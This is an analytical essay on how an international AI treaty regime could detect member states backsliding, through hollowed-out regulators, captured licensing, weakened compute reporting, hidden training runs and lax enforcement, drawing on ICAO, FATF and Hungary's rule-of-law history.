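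If a treaty forbids only undeclared runs, inspectors who find 10,000 undeclared chips would still have to prove that the chips were used for one. The host could say that the chips were forecasting the weather, that the project was military and therefore exempt, or that a company had acted without permission. By then the staff may have erased the records. A treaty that forbids undeclared chips, as MIRI's would above a small limit, avoids most of these arguments because having the chips would itself be a breach.

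So how easily backsliding can be proved depends at least as much on how negotiators write the duty as on the form the backsliding takes. Detection is harder to improve, because rewriting a treaty doesn't strengthen physical signs such as the heat from a small building.

### How members would look

Almost every regime has members report on themselves, because self-reporting is cheap and regular. It works well when a government has lost the capacity to comply and is willing to say so. A dishonest government can defeat it, but only by making false statements, which give inspectors specific figures to check and may themselves be breaches.

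In peer review, experts from other members or from the regime's staff read the laws, interview officials and look at a sample of cases. It suits checks on regulators, licensing and enforcement, where most of the evidence is files and people's explanations. But the host knows when the experts are coming and may be able to postpone the visit.

Inspection on suspicion can turn a sign of a violation into proof, but inspectors need that sign first. A guilty host might also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues point out that a regime can treat refusal as a breach of procedure, or presume that the host has something to hide, as the nuclear regime does. Members could then reach a finding without seeing inside the building.

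Whistleblowers are most useful for detecting hidden runs and captured licensing, because they can say where to look and which documents to request. A single employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the regime would normally need to confirm the account by other means.

Outside measurement, such as the air sampling that exposed CFC-11 production, needs the least help from the member, but the amount of help varies by method. Koopmanschap and Barten sort methods of finding hidden data centres by whether a foreign state can use them alone, needs permission to fly over the territory, or needs the co-operation of utilities. A member could therefore backslide by quietly withdrawing permissions it gave at the start.

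Measurements can also be ambiguous. Satellites have trouble with sites below about 10 megawatts, and many larger sites are legitimate. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above that size. They add that the signs of an underground data centre may look like those of any other underground construction. Even a large site could stay off the public grid by running its own reactor, since those on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

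Outsiders who are given access may still be unable to show others what they saw. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely gave its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which is a sensible minimum. Under a similar arrangement in an AI regime, experts could say whether something was wrong, but other governments would have to take their word for it.

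### Aviation and money laundering: laws ahead of results

Two existing regimes served as models for Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. Both review their members in enough detail to show how well peer review tracks a member's decline.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation safety. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains the method. Auditors used a list of 790 questions in 2022–2024, each of which a state passes or fails, and the score is:

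score = questions passed ÷ questions that apply × 100

If ICAO's auditors can't obtain enough evidence that a state complies, they record a deficiency. The state therefore has to prove its compliance, which is much easier for the regime than having to prove a breach. ICAO also publishes scores by country, and it flags a "significant safety concern" when a state's oversight is insufficient, even if no particular airline or aircraft is known to be unsafe (ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*).

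The questions cover eight elements of oversight. The averages for five of them, across 159 states, show where progress is slow.

| Element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% |

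The improvement in staff is an encouraging sign that regimes can build capacity. But states are still much better at passing laws than at making companies fix problems, and the gap between those two scores grew from 18.8 to 21.2 points over the decade. Across North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the average score for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0% to 56.6%.

FATF's reviews separate laws from results even more sharply. One set of ratings covers technical compliance, meaning whether a country has adopted the measures in FATF's 40 recommendations. Another covers effectiveness, meaning whether the system achieves 11 intended outcomes. FATF (2022) reported on 120 jurisdictions:

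| Area | Adequate laws | Effective in practice |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 76% | – |
| Supervision of banks and other businesses | – | 10% |
| Finding out who really owns companies | 52% | 9% |

The share with satisfactory laws had been only 36% in 2012. Newer figures show the same pattern. Technical compliance now exceeds 75% in all major areas of FATF's work, according to NGM's summary of FATF's latest annual report. But in its 2025 update on terrorist financing, FATF said that 69% of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating and prosecuting it and in securing convictions. Family Wealth Report noted that one effectiveness measure in an index by the Basel Institute on Governance fell from 24% to 22%, while Money Laundering Bulletin's *Basel Institute index signals dip in AML effectiveness* reported that technical compliance was improving.

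Part of FATF's gap comes from how it compiles ratings. The 2022 report used each country's latest rating for laws, including upgrades since its main review, but took the effectiveness rating from the main review. A country that had since improved in both might therefore get credit only for its laws. ICAO has a similar problem, because its staff can check a new law remotely but usually have to visit to see whether anyone applies it. These methods probably exaggerate the gap somewhat in both regimes, but hardly enough to explain the difference between 52% and 9%.

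An AI regime that combined its scores for law and practice into one total could miss backsliding. Suppose it asks 60 questions about a member's laws and 40 about its practice. The member first passes 45 and 30, for a total of 75. Four years later it passes 57 and 20. Its total has risen to 77, even though the share of practice questions it passes has fallen from three-quarters to half.

Rankings can mislead in the same way. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) ranks Finland lowest for money laundering risk, even though its score had worsened slightly, because other countries had higher risk scores. It also describes a gradual decline among several historically strong performers. Reviewers might visit such countries less often because of their reputation, which would be a mistake if the aim is to catch backsliding.

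### What an alarm is worth

An alarm in any of these systems might be false. Suppose that a member has a 2% chance of committing a serious breach in a given year. A yearly test catches 80% of breaches, but it also gives a false alarm for 5% of honest members. In 1,000 such tests there would be 20 breaches, of which the test catches 16. The other 980 tests would produce 49 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore:

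16 ÷ (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

Most alarms would be false simply because most members are honest. The table shows how much each change to the assumptions would help.

| Change | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The test catches 95% of breaches | 28% |
| Only 1% of honest members set off an alarm | 62% |
| Members have a 10% yearly chance of a breach | 64% |
| A second, independent test must also raise an alarm | 84% |

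Lowering the rate of false alarms helps far more than making the test more sensitive, which has little effect. The second test is the most practical improvement, but together the two tests would catch only 64% of breaches. They must also be independent, because if both depend on electricity use, the same cold store could cause a false alarm in both.

With 50 members, this test would raise about three alarms a year. Imposing sanctions after each one would usually punish an innocent member, but three a year is few enough for the regime to ask questions about each. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the chance that the member committed a breach from 2% to about 0.4%.

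### A decline of four points a year

The breach considered so far was a single event, but regulators usually decay slowly. Suppose a regime scores each member every year against a baseline of 100, and one member's score falls by four points a year. Officials might use one of three rules to decide when to act.

The simplest test flags any member whose score falls by 20 points in one year, and it would never detect this decline. Another flags any score at least 20 points below the baseline. The third keeps a running total. Each year, officials take the distance below the baseline, subtract two points to allow for harmless variation, and add the result to the total, which can't drop below zero. They act when the total passes 15. Factories use a similar method to detect when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

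| Year | Score | Fall during the year | Distance below baseline | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 92 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 88 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 84 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 20 | 50 |

The running sum passes its limit in year three, two years before the score is 20 points below the baseline, because it includes the member's shortfalls from earlier years.

When scores contain errors, the sum also accumulates the chance errors that make an honest member look worse than it is. The next table assumes 30 honest members whose true scores stay at 100, and random measurement errors with a standard deviation of four or eight points. With a standard deviation of four, about two-thirds of measured scores fall within four points of the true score.

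| Rule | Flags the decline above in | False alarms, errors of 4 | False alarms, errors of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 20 in a year | Never | One in 160 years | About one a year |
| 20 below baseline | Year 5 | Practically none | One in 5 years |
| Running sum above 15 | Year 3 | One in 9 years | Nearly two a year |
| Running sum above 30 | Year 4 | One in 390 years | One in 2 years |

If the scores are fairly accurate, the running sum is clearly the best of these rules. If they are poor, a limit of 15 would wrongly flag nearly two members a year. Doubling the limit would remove about three-quarters of those false alarms but delay detection by a year. The right limit also depends on what an alarm leads to, because two unnecessary letters a year would do little harm, while two unnecessary trade bans could destroy the regime.

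An error in the baseline is worse than one in a yearly score, because it never averages out. If reviewers set an honest member's baseline four points too high, the member would seem to fall four points short every year. Its running sum would grow by two points a year and pass 15 in year eight. Reviewers should therefore measure the baseline more than once before relying on it.

Changes in the questions can have a similar effect. ICAO recalculates every state's score when it revises its list of questions, and it uses a new edition for audits starting after 1 July 2025. Boguslavska also warns that yearly reviews of the Basel index's method may make its results harder to compare over time. An AI regime would have to change its questions often, as models change. It could keep some old questions for a few years after each revision, so that officials can tell whether a member's score changed because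 of the member's conduct or only because of the new questions.

These rules also need yearly scores, which existing regimes don't produce from visits. ICAO reports carrying out 97 activities under its safety programme in 2022–2024, including workshops and remote checks. Spread evenly over 193 states, that is one activity per state about every six years. States also had ten activities postponed. If reviewers visited the declining member only after six years, its score would already have fallen by 24 points, enough for even the crudest rule to detect. A regime could score members between visits using their own figures on staff, budgets and inspections, and use the visits to check those figures.

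### States that want to stay undiscovered

A regime may not need to catch every breach if it can discourage states from trying. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied participants who are willing to cheat but don't want others to find out. Applied to a state, the idea is that it will keep its promises if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

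This resembles Becker's condition for deterring companies, but a state that is caught would face far more than a fine. Other members might resume their own banned projects, cut off its chip supplies or stop trusting it on other matters. If the state would lose four times as much from being caught as it could gain from backsliding, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

Even modest monitoring can be useful, because a hidden project must evade every check to stay hidden. Small chances of detection add up over many independent checks, as they do over many potential whistleblowers. For this reason, verification researchers often prefer combining several imperfect methods to searching for one perfect method.

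The objection is that a state fears being believed guilty, and an alarm will convince others only if alarms are usually right. In the earlier example, three alarms out of four were false. If members grew tired of false alarms and acted on only one alarm in four, the chance that a breach led to consequences would fall from 80% to 20%, below the 25% needed to deter cheating. A guilty state could also blame a faulty sensor, and many governments would accept the excuse because sensors often are faulty.

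Acting on every alarm would punish honest members too. If the false alarm rate were 5% a year, a member that never cheated would have a 40% chance of being wrongly accused at least once in ten years. False alarms also weaken the incentive to stay honest. If a cheater has an 80% chance of being punished each year, cheating makes punishment 16 times as likely when the false alarm rate is 5%, but only twice as likely when it is 40%. Acting on doubtful evidence can be disastrous. In 2003 the American and British governments went to war partly because they had concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors then failed to find.

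The covert-adversary argument seems sound if the regime can establish what caused an alarm. Members could test their equipment on work known to be innocent, publish how often it fails, and agree in advance on the steps that follow an alarm. Each step should give inspectors more access, until they can tell whether the cause was an error or a breach. A member's equipment failing much more often than the published rate would itself be a reason to investigate.

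The argument mainly covers hidden training runs and false reports. A government that freezes its regulator's budget or drops a prosecution often does so openly, expecting other members to see it but disagree about what it means. Better sensors would not deter such a government, though clearer duties and a body willing to rule on whether members have met them might.

### Detection time and the pace of AI

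A two-year delay may be tolerable in aviation, where aircraft change slowly, but AI models change much faster. METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

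The table shows how much the horizon would grow during several delays if this continued, and if progress were half as fast.

| Delay | Example | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Adoption to publication of a FATF review | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | One yearly review | 10 times | 3 times |
| 27 months | The ruling on Hungary's commissioner | 180 times | 13 times |
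| 3 years | The running sum above; MONEYVAL's wait before special procedures | 1,000 times | 32 times |

FATF members adopted reviews of Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, with publication due in September or October after a check for quality and consistency (FATF, 2026). At the pace METR has measured, AI models' time horizon would roughly double between adoption and publication.

The 1,000-fold figure is not a forecast, because no one knows whether the trend will last three years. The trend so far is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so growth over a year would still be between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times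 could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, real work would lag the tests by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October, so the slower column of the table may be more accurate for real research. Even then, a three-year delay would be far too long.

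Late detection has different consequences for different forms of backsliding. A government can rehire engineers and reopen a dropped case, although it can't undo what companies released in the meantime. A hidden training run may last only a month, and afterwards the model exists whatever the regime decides. Detecting it late could still help limit how the state uses the model.

A regime could detect a decline sooner by collecting figures more often. If the declining member reported every quarter and its score fell by one point each time, the running sum would pass 15 after two years instead of three, with the same allowance and limit. Collecting four times as many figures would also cause roughly four times as many false alarms, unless each quarterly figure were more accurate than a yearly one.

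Getting figures sooner would not speed up the formal finding, which took up nearly all the time in the Hungarian case. Members could agree on mild measures that start when there is a credible sign of backsliding and end automatically if the suspicion proves wrong. A developer might have to pause a disputed run for two weeks while inspectors examined its records, or a member with a failing regulator might have to let foreign experts test its next model before release. These measures would burden innocent members, so they would be acceptable only if false alarms were rare. The test described earlier is wrong three times out of four, so a two-week pause based on it would be hard to defend unless a second test gave the same result.

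## Which forms resemble rule-of-law backsliding

Political scientists have spent more than a decade studying how elected governments weaken the courts and agencies that restrain them. If a member of an AI regime backslid in the same way, other members would know roughly what to expect next. No AI regime exists to test this, so the verdicts on the five forms are judgements based on theories of democratic decline, the recent history of Hungary and Poland, and one dispute over the EU's AI Act.

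### How elected governments weaken checks

The most influential definition of rule-of-law backsliding comes from *Illiberalism Within* (2017), in which the legal scholars Laurent Pech and Kim Lane Scheppele reviewed how the governments of Hungary and Poland had removed checks on their own power. They define backsliding as a process in which elected authorities deliberately carry out plans to "systematically weaken, annihilate or capture internal checks on power" in order to dismantle the liberal democratic state and keep the dominant party in office for the long term. Their Verfassungsblog article *What is Rule of Law Backsliding?* (2018) adds that the word "backsliding" implies that a country was once better and then regressed.

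In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo calls the usual method executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on them one at a time. Krim's *Democratic Erosion in Central Europe* (2026) explains that each step may look legitimate, but together they can disable a democracy, and the slow pace makes it hard to recognise the danger in time. Scheppele uses the term autocratic legalism for leaders' use of their election victories to remove legal limits by legal means. Krim traces the idea to Javier Corrales's work on Venezuela, which found that the government expanded its powers by law, interpreted other laws selectively, and sometimes didn't apply them.

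Hungary is the standard example. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote, which was enough to rewrite the constitution without other parties' votes. The new majority enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15. It also let citizens bring individual complaints to the court, which gave the judges more work, so critics couldn't easily tell whether the government was packing the court or staffing it properly. The government then cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. Senior judges held the leading posts, so this opened up nearly half the presidencies of the lower courts. The European Court of Justice ruled against the lower age in November 2012, but only on the grounds of age discrimination, and by then the government had filled many of the posts.

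Poland's Law and Justice party came to power in 2015 without enough seats to amend the constitution. It used ordinary laws to take over the Constitutional Tribunal and to create a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for the content of their rulings. Some of this was unlawful, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that the rebuilt tribunal was not a "tribunal established by law". Krim concludes that governments often combine lawful steps with openly illegal ones, which they use when the legal route is too slow.

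### Six tests

These accounts suggest six tests for a decline under an AI regime:

- Lawful steps: each measure follows the country's own legal procedures.
- Small steps: no single measure does most of the damage.
- Checking bodies as the target: the measures weaken an institution whose job is to restrain those in power.
- Intent: the government plans the decline.
- Self-entrenchment: each step makes the next one easier, or makes the decline harder to reverse.
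- No clear line: outsiders can't name the moment when the member broke its obligations.

| Form | Lawful | Small steps | Checking body | Intent | Self-entrenching | No clear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowed-out regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Captured licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Weakened compute reports | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
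| Hidden training run | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Lax enforcement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Hollowing out passes four tests easily. A government may lawfully leave posts vacant or freeze a budget, no single vacancy matters much, and a treaty that requires only "adequate" staff sets no clear threshold. The target is a checking body, but an AI regulator mostly restrains companies, whereas a constitutional court restrains the government. The regulator gets in the government's way only when ministers want a favour for a developer or run a project of their own. Often the government doesn't intend the decline, because engineers also leave for better pay. The decline entrenches itself to some extent, since good engineers avoid an agency that has lost its best people, but a new government with money could probably rebuild the agency within a few years.

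Captured licensing most resembles rule-of-law backsliding. Officials can grant each waiver within their lawful discretion, and a pattern becomes visible only after many waivers. Capture is also the form most likely to entrench itself. Developers that profit from easy licences have more money to spend on influence, and officials who hope to work for them have less reason to be strict. But capture entrenches certain firms, whereas Pech and Scheppele are concerned with a ruling party. The verdict on intent is "partly" because the firms do most of the planning. Abby Innes's theory of state capture, which Krim describes, is closer to captured licensing because it covers business elites that dominate a state as well as parties that seek to monopolise it.

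Weakened reporting partly resembles rule-of-law backsliding. A ministry that raises a threshold or widens the defence exemption acts lawfully and can cite an honest reason, but one that submits false figures deliberately breaks a clear rule. Either can happen gradually. The regulator keeps its staff and independence but loses the information it needs. This is similar to what Krim calls "emptying", in which a government removes whole categories of law from a court's review. Weakened reporting is only partly entrenched because the duties are fairly easy to restore, though nobody can fully reconstruct the records from the years when they lapsed.

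A hidden training run differs from rule-of-law backsliding in four ways. It is illegal from the start, it breaks a numerical limit, a single run can do all the damage, and it bypasses the regulator but leaves it intact. Like backsliding, it is intentional if the state knows about it, though a company may hide a run from its own government. If the run succeeds, a government might use a uniquely capable model to stay in power, but the run could just as well fail.

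Lax enforcement resembles rule-of-law backsliding almost as closely as hollowing out does. Not applying the law is one of the three techniques Corrales identified. A prosecutor who drops a case usually acts within the law, and the public may learn of the practice only after several cases have been dropped. However, a single order can also bring it about, as the American pause in foreign bribery cases did. The prosecutor's office remains intact, and the government may want only to protect jobs. An unpunished breach makes the next one somewhat harder to punish, because the second company can demand the same treatment. But a new prosecutor could announce a stricter policy and apply it from then on.

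Intent and self-entrenchment are central to Pech and Scheppele's definition, but they are the criteria that the four slower forms meet least well. These forms therefore resemble rule-of-law backsliding mostly in method. The resemblance can help other members recognise a decline, but it does little to explain why the decline is happening.

### Lawful parts of an unlawful whole

In 2013 Scheppele coined the word "Frankenstate" for a country that combines parts of other democracies' institutions into something undemocratic. The Verfassungsblog article describes how new autocrats look for the worst practices of good states and copy them. They can then accuse anyone who objects of double standards.

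A member of an AI regime could assemble a feeble system in the same way, using rules that already exist:

- an exclusion for military systems, from the EU's AI Act
- compute estimates that may be 30% out, from the European Commission's guidelines
- one official who alone can bring cases, from California's SB 53
- a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation, from New York's RAISE Act

Each of these four rules is defensible in its original setting. But a member that adopted only these four could move its most dangerous project to the defence ministry, let other developers understate their training runs, and rely on one loyal official to drop any case. A reviewer using a checklist would still record that the member had a reporting rule, an enforcer and a penalty.

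Reviewers could avoid this mistake by tracing one hypothetical breach through the whole system. They might suppose that the country's largest developer had trained a model ten times the permitted size, then ask who would notice, who could demand the records, who could stop the release and what would happen if that person refused. The answers would reveal any step that was missing, which reviewers might overlook if they scored each institution separately.

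It is harder to rule against a member's system as a whole. The European Court of Justice came close on 21 April 2026 in *Hungary*, its ruling on a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. According to Wahl (2026), the Court called the law's provisions a "coordinated series of discriminatory measures" and found, for the first time, a breach of the EU's founding values. The Court considered the measures together, but many of them also broke specific EU rules, so it was not ruling against a system whose parts were all lawful. It said that only manifest and particularly serious breaches would qualify, and it ruled almost five years after the law was passed. An AI regime that wanted to judge a member's system as a whole would have to write that power into the treaty, and other members would be wise to use it sparingly.

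### Where the comparison breaks down

Pech and Scheppele describe a plan to keep a party in power. Most governments that neglect an AI regulator have no such plan, so it would be unfair to call them all backsliders in the original sense. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the word "erosion" because it suggests a process that nobody chose. In those terms, a regulator that loses its engineers to higher salaries is eroding, while a minister who blocks new appointments is weakening it deliberately.

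An observer also cannot identify the strategy from the measures alone. In July 2026 Hungary's new parliament amended the constitution to undo much of Orbán's system. The amendment ended the president's term at once and set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them in September, as Wahl reports. An observer who counted shortened terms would have to flag this reform alongside the removal of the Hungarian data commissioner in 2011. The new government says it is restoring the rule of law. It also gave the court back its full jurisdiction and the right to choose its own president, and an outsider has to look at such further steps to tell repair from another takeover.

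The original concept also assumes that a country once had independent institutions. For this reason, Grillo and colleagues treat changes within established autocracies separately. China would be a founding member under both MIRI's agreement and Plan A, and a Chinese AI regulator would have no independence from the ruling party to lose. But it could lose technical staff, and inspectors could lose access to data centres. For such members, the regime should measure these practical losses rather than apply rule-of-law theory. The European Union long assumed, mistakenly, that candidates which passed its checks before accession would not backslide afterwards.

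Rule-of-law backsliding and weak AI regulation also differ in whom they harm. When a government packs a court, its own citizens bear most of the harm and can eventually vote it out. Hungarians voted theirs out on 12 April 2026, after 16 years, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats on a turnout of 79%. If a weak AI regulator lets a dangerous model through, many of the victims may live abroad, with no vote in the regulator's country and often no court to turn to. Voters at home may even gain from the leniency.

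The general model that Grillo and colleagues use to compare theories makes this point more exactly. A leader tries to remove a constraint, and a "restrainer", such as a court or an opposition party, decides whether to resist. Resistance has a cost and succeeds with some probability. A restrainer that cares only about harm in its own country should therefore resist if:

chance of success × total harm × share of the harm at home > cost of resisting

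Suppose the total harm is 100, the burden of resisting is 10 and resistance works half the time. With these invented figures, the restrainer should resist only if more than 20% of the harm would fall at home. The harm from a packed court easily meets that condition, but the harm from a lenient licence for an exported model might not. Foreign governments would then have to resist instead, for example by refusing to recognise the member's licences. This weakens the comparison with domestic politics but makes the AI problem look worse, since fewer people inside the country have a reason to stop the decline.

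### Facial recognition at Budapest Pride

Hungary also provides a case that involves both rule-of-law backsliding and AI regulation. On 18 March 2025, its parliament banned Pride marches and public support for LGBTQI+ rights at assemblies. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports that the law passed in one day, without public scrutiny. People who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to the legal journal eucrim.

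The same law widened police use of facial recognition by changing one item in the list of permitted purposes. Police could previously use automated matching for crimes and for petty offences that carried a custodial sentence. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026) explains that from 15 April 2025 they could use it for any petty offence. These offences included attending a banned march and jaywalking. The system searches a database of faces that a state institute has built since 2015 from identity cards and driving licences (Euronews).

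The AI Act has prohibited police from identifying people in public spaces in real time since 2 February 2025, with narrow exceptions such as terrorist threats. Hungary passed its law just over six weeks later. Whether the law broke the ban depends on what "real time" means, because the Act treats later searches of recorded images only as high-risk, under rules that the EU has since postponed. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that a Commission spokesperson said the law's legality would depend on this distinction.

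Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thought such use was no longer permitted (heise online's *Pride parades*). The civil liberties group Liberties argues that the Hungarian system counts as real-time, because a retrospective system uses images that somebody produced independently of the search. These are serious arguments, but no court has ruled on them.

The police banned the June 2025 march, and an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people marched anyway. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that observers saw facial recognition vans there and at the Pride march in Pécs. The sightings show that the police had the equipment on site, but not that they used it to identify or fine anyone. Prosecutors charged organisers of both marches, then dropped the charges on 4 June 2026, after the change of government. ECNL also notes that the law's facial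 recognition provisions remained unchallenged a year after it passed.

Hungary's wider permission for facial recognition may well still be in law. The police let the June 2026 Budapest Pride march go ahead although the law banning it was still in force (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). That month the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other groups asked parliament to restore the old limits on facial recognition. In July the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ, 2026) wrote that the European Court's ruling had emptied the ban of its content but that parliament still needed to repeal it. On 13 October parliament removed the "propaganda" clauses on which the ban relied (Meduza, 2026, *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions*). That vote concerned the child protection law and didn't necessarily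 change police powers.

Under the six tests, the amendment was small and followed domestic procedure, and the vague term "real time" set no clear limit. The government openly intended to stop Pride. But the amendment targeted citizens and their right to assemble rather than a body that checks the government, and it didn't prevent Fidesz from losing the next election. The case most resembles the dispute over what counts as "a training run", because in both a government can exploit an undefined term for a long time before anyone obtains a ruling.

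It also shows that enforcement can change while the law stays the same. Police enforced the ban in 2025 and ignored it in 2026. This change favoured the public, but a regime that only read members' statutes would have missed it, and would also miss a change that harmed the public.

### Technical duties and political ones

Some promises are less politically sensitive than one about protests. *After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) found that in their first four years of membership, the post-communist states that joined the EU in 2004 complied with EU law better than almost all the older members, judging by the number of cases the Commission opened against members for breaking it. Many observers had expected the new members to slip, because the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. A likely reason they did well is that they had built efficient machinery for passing EU rules while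 they were candidates.

That is encouraging for an AI regime that requires preparation before entry, but the finding has limits. The Commission opens cases most easily when a state hasn't passed a required law, and has more trouble spotting a law that nobody applies. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib studied EU social law in four of the new members, including Hungary, and found that much of it was not applied in practice. Good compliance with technical law also failed to predict later respect for the rule of law. Hungary was among the new members that Sedelmeier found complied well, and two years after his article its government began to dismantle the checks on its power.

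Some AI duties resemble technical law. Filing a compute report or naming a regulator is easy for a government and threatens nobody important. Refusing a licence to the country's best developer, or opening a military data centre to inspectors, is much more like a democratic norm in one respect, because those in power must give up something they value. Hungary already shows this difference under the AI Act. By June 2026 it was one of only nine EU members that had named both kinds of AI authority, but its facial recognition clause was still in force. Completing paperwork on time is therefore weak evidence of how a member will treat duties that require it to give up something it values.

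Worldwide figures also support this. *Rule-of-Law Backsliding* (2025) uses the World Justice Project's scores for 102 countries to identify which parts of the rule of law declined between 2015 and 2022.

| Indicator | Countries where it fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rule of law | 74% | −3.1% |
| Fundamental rights | 76% | −6.7% |
| Constraints on government powers | 68% | −5.1% |
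| State capacity | 56% | −0.3% |

State capacity, meaning here how well the regulatory, security and justice systems work, barely changed on average, while limits on government power weakened considerably. According to the study, autocrats have mixed incentives, since an effective administration can meet citizens' demands and tighten control over them. A government could therefore undermine its courts and still run a competent AI regulator, particularly one that helps it watch private companies. A respected democracy could also let its AI regulator decay. Other members shouldn't judge a country's compliance on AI by its general rule-of-law score.

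### Can anyone measure erosion?

The World Justice Project's scores come from surveys of the public and of legal experts, so they partly measure opinion. Political scientists disagree about how far to trust such figures. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, first published in 2023, Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for global democratic decline in measures that don't depend on expert judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little change over the previous decade, although well-known indices based on expert ratings had fallen. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier or stricter, perhaps because the news so often covered democratic decline. They did not deny that particular countries had declined.

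Researchers from V-Dem, a project that produces one of those indices, replied that their tests found little sign of growing pessimism among their experts. They also argued that the objective indicators capture only part of democracy. Michael Miller similarly argued that the objective approach works badly, particularly in democracies. A leader who captures the courts and the broadcasters can still hold elections on time and sometimes lose them. Grillo and colleagues leave open whether backsliding is now more common than democratisation.

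Counts of an AI regulator's staff or inspections are hard to dispute but easy to inflate. Experts can notice when the quality of its work falls, but a few AI accidents might make them judge every regulator more harshly. A regime should collect both counts and expert assessments, and investigate when the two differ.

An AI regime could also check whether its reviewers have become stricter or more lenient. V-Dem asks its experts to rate descriptions of imaginary countries, which helps it compare how strict they are. The regime could have its reviewers score the same fictional regulator every two years. If that score fell from 70 to 64 between 2028 and 2032, and a member's score also fell by six points, the reviewers would probably have become stricter, and the member might not have declined at all. This wouldn't detect a bias against one country, so the regime would still need reviewers from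 several states.

### How the forms could combine

The five forms may be more dangerous together than their separate descriptions suggest. The following sequence is a hypothesis about how a decline could spread, and nobody has observed it under an AI regime.

Backsliding could start when a regulator loses most of its engineers. The remaining officials still receive compute reports, but they no longer have time to compare a developer's figures with its chips and power use. Suppose the country has 20 data centres and the regulator used to check ten thoroughly each year, chosen at random. If one site reports false figures and a check always exposes them, the site has a 12.5% chance of going undetected for three years (0.5^3). If the regulator has only enough staff for two checks a year, that chance rises to 73% (0.9^3). A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP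 well within that time.

If the developer later wanted to sell the resulting model, it would have to explain how it had trained the model. A captured licensing office could accept a vague account or treat the model as an update of an older one. If somebody noticed the missing compute, a prosecutor used to sparing domestic firms could close the case without a finding. The developer would then have no violation on record when its licence came up for renewal.

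Breaches can in turn weaken oversight. A government with a secret project has a new reason to keep its regulator weak, since capable engineers there might find the project by accident. Developers that see breaches go unpunished will put less effort into their reports. Once a regulator has approved several models on poor evidence, its officials have a personal interest in not reviewing those approvals.

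One form of backsliding would sometimes hinder another. Engineers who leave a failing regulator know what it has stopped checking, and some may tell a journalist or the regime. A company that has captured its regulator would still want the regulator to catch a rival's hidden training run. A government with something to hide might even pay for an excellent regulator, to reassure foreigners and keep track of private chips. So one can't tell from a regulator's strength alone whether the government is hiding a project.

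Members could still act on the likely links between forms of backsliding. When a regulator's technical staff shrinks sharply, the regime could send its own inspectors to the data centres that the regulator no longer visits. Members wouldn't first have to decide whether the government had planned the decline.
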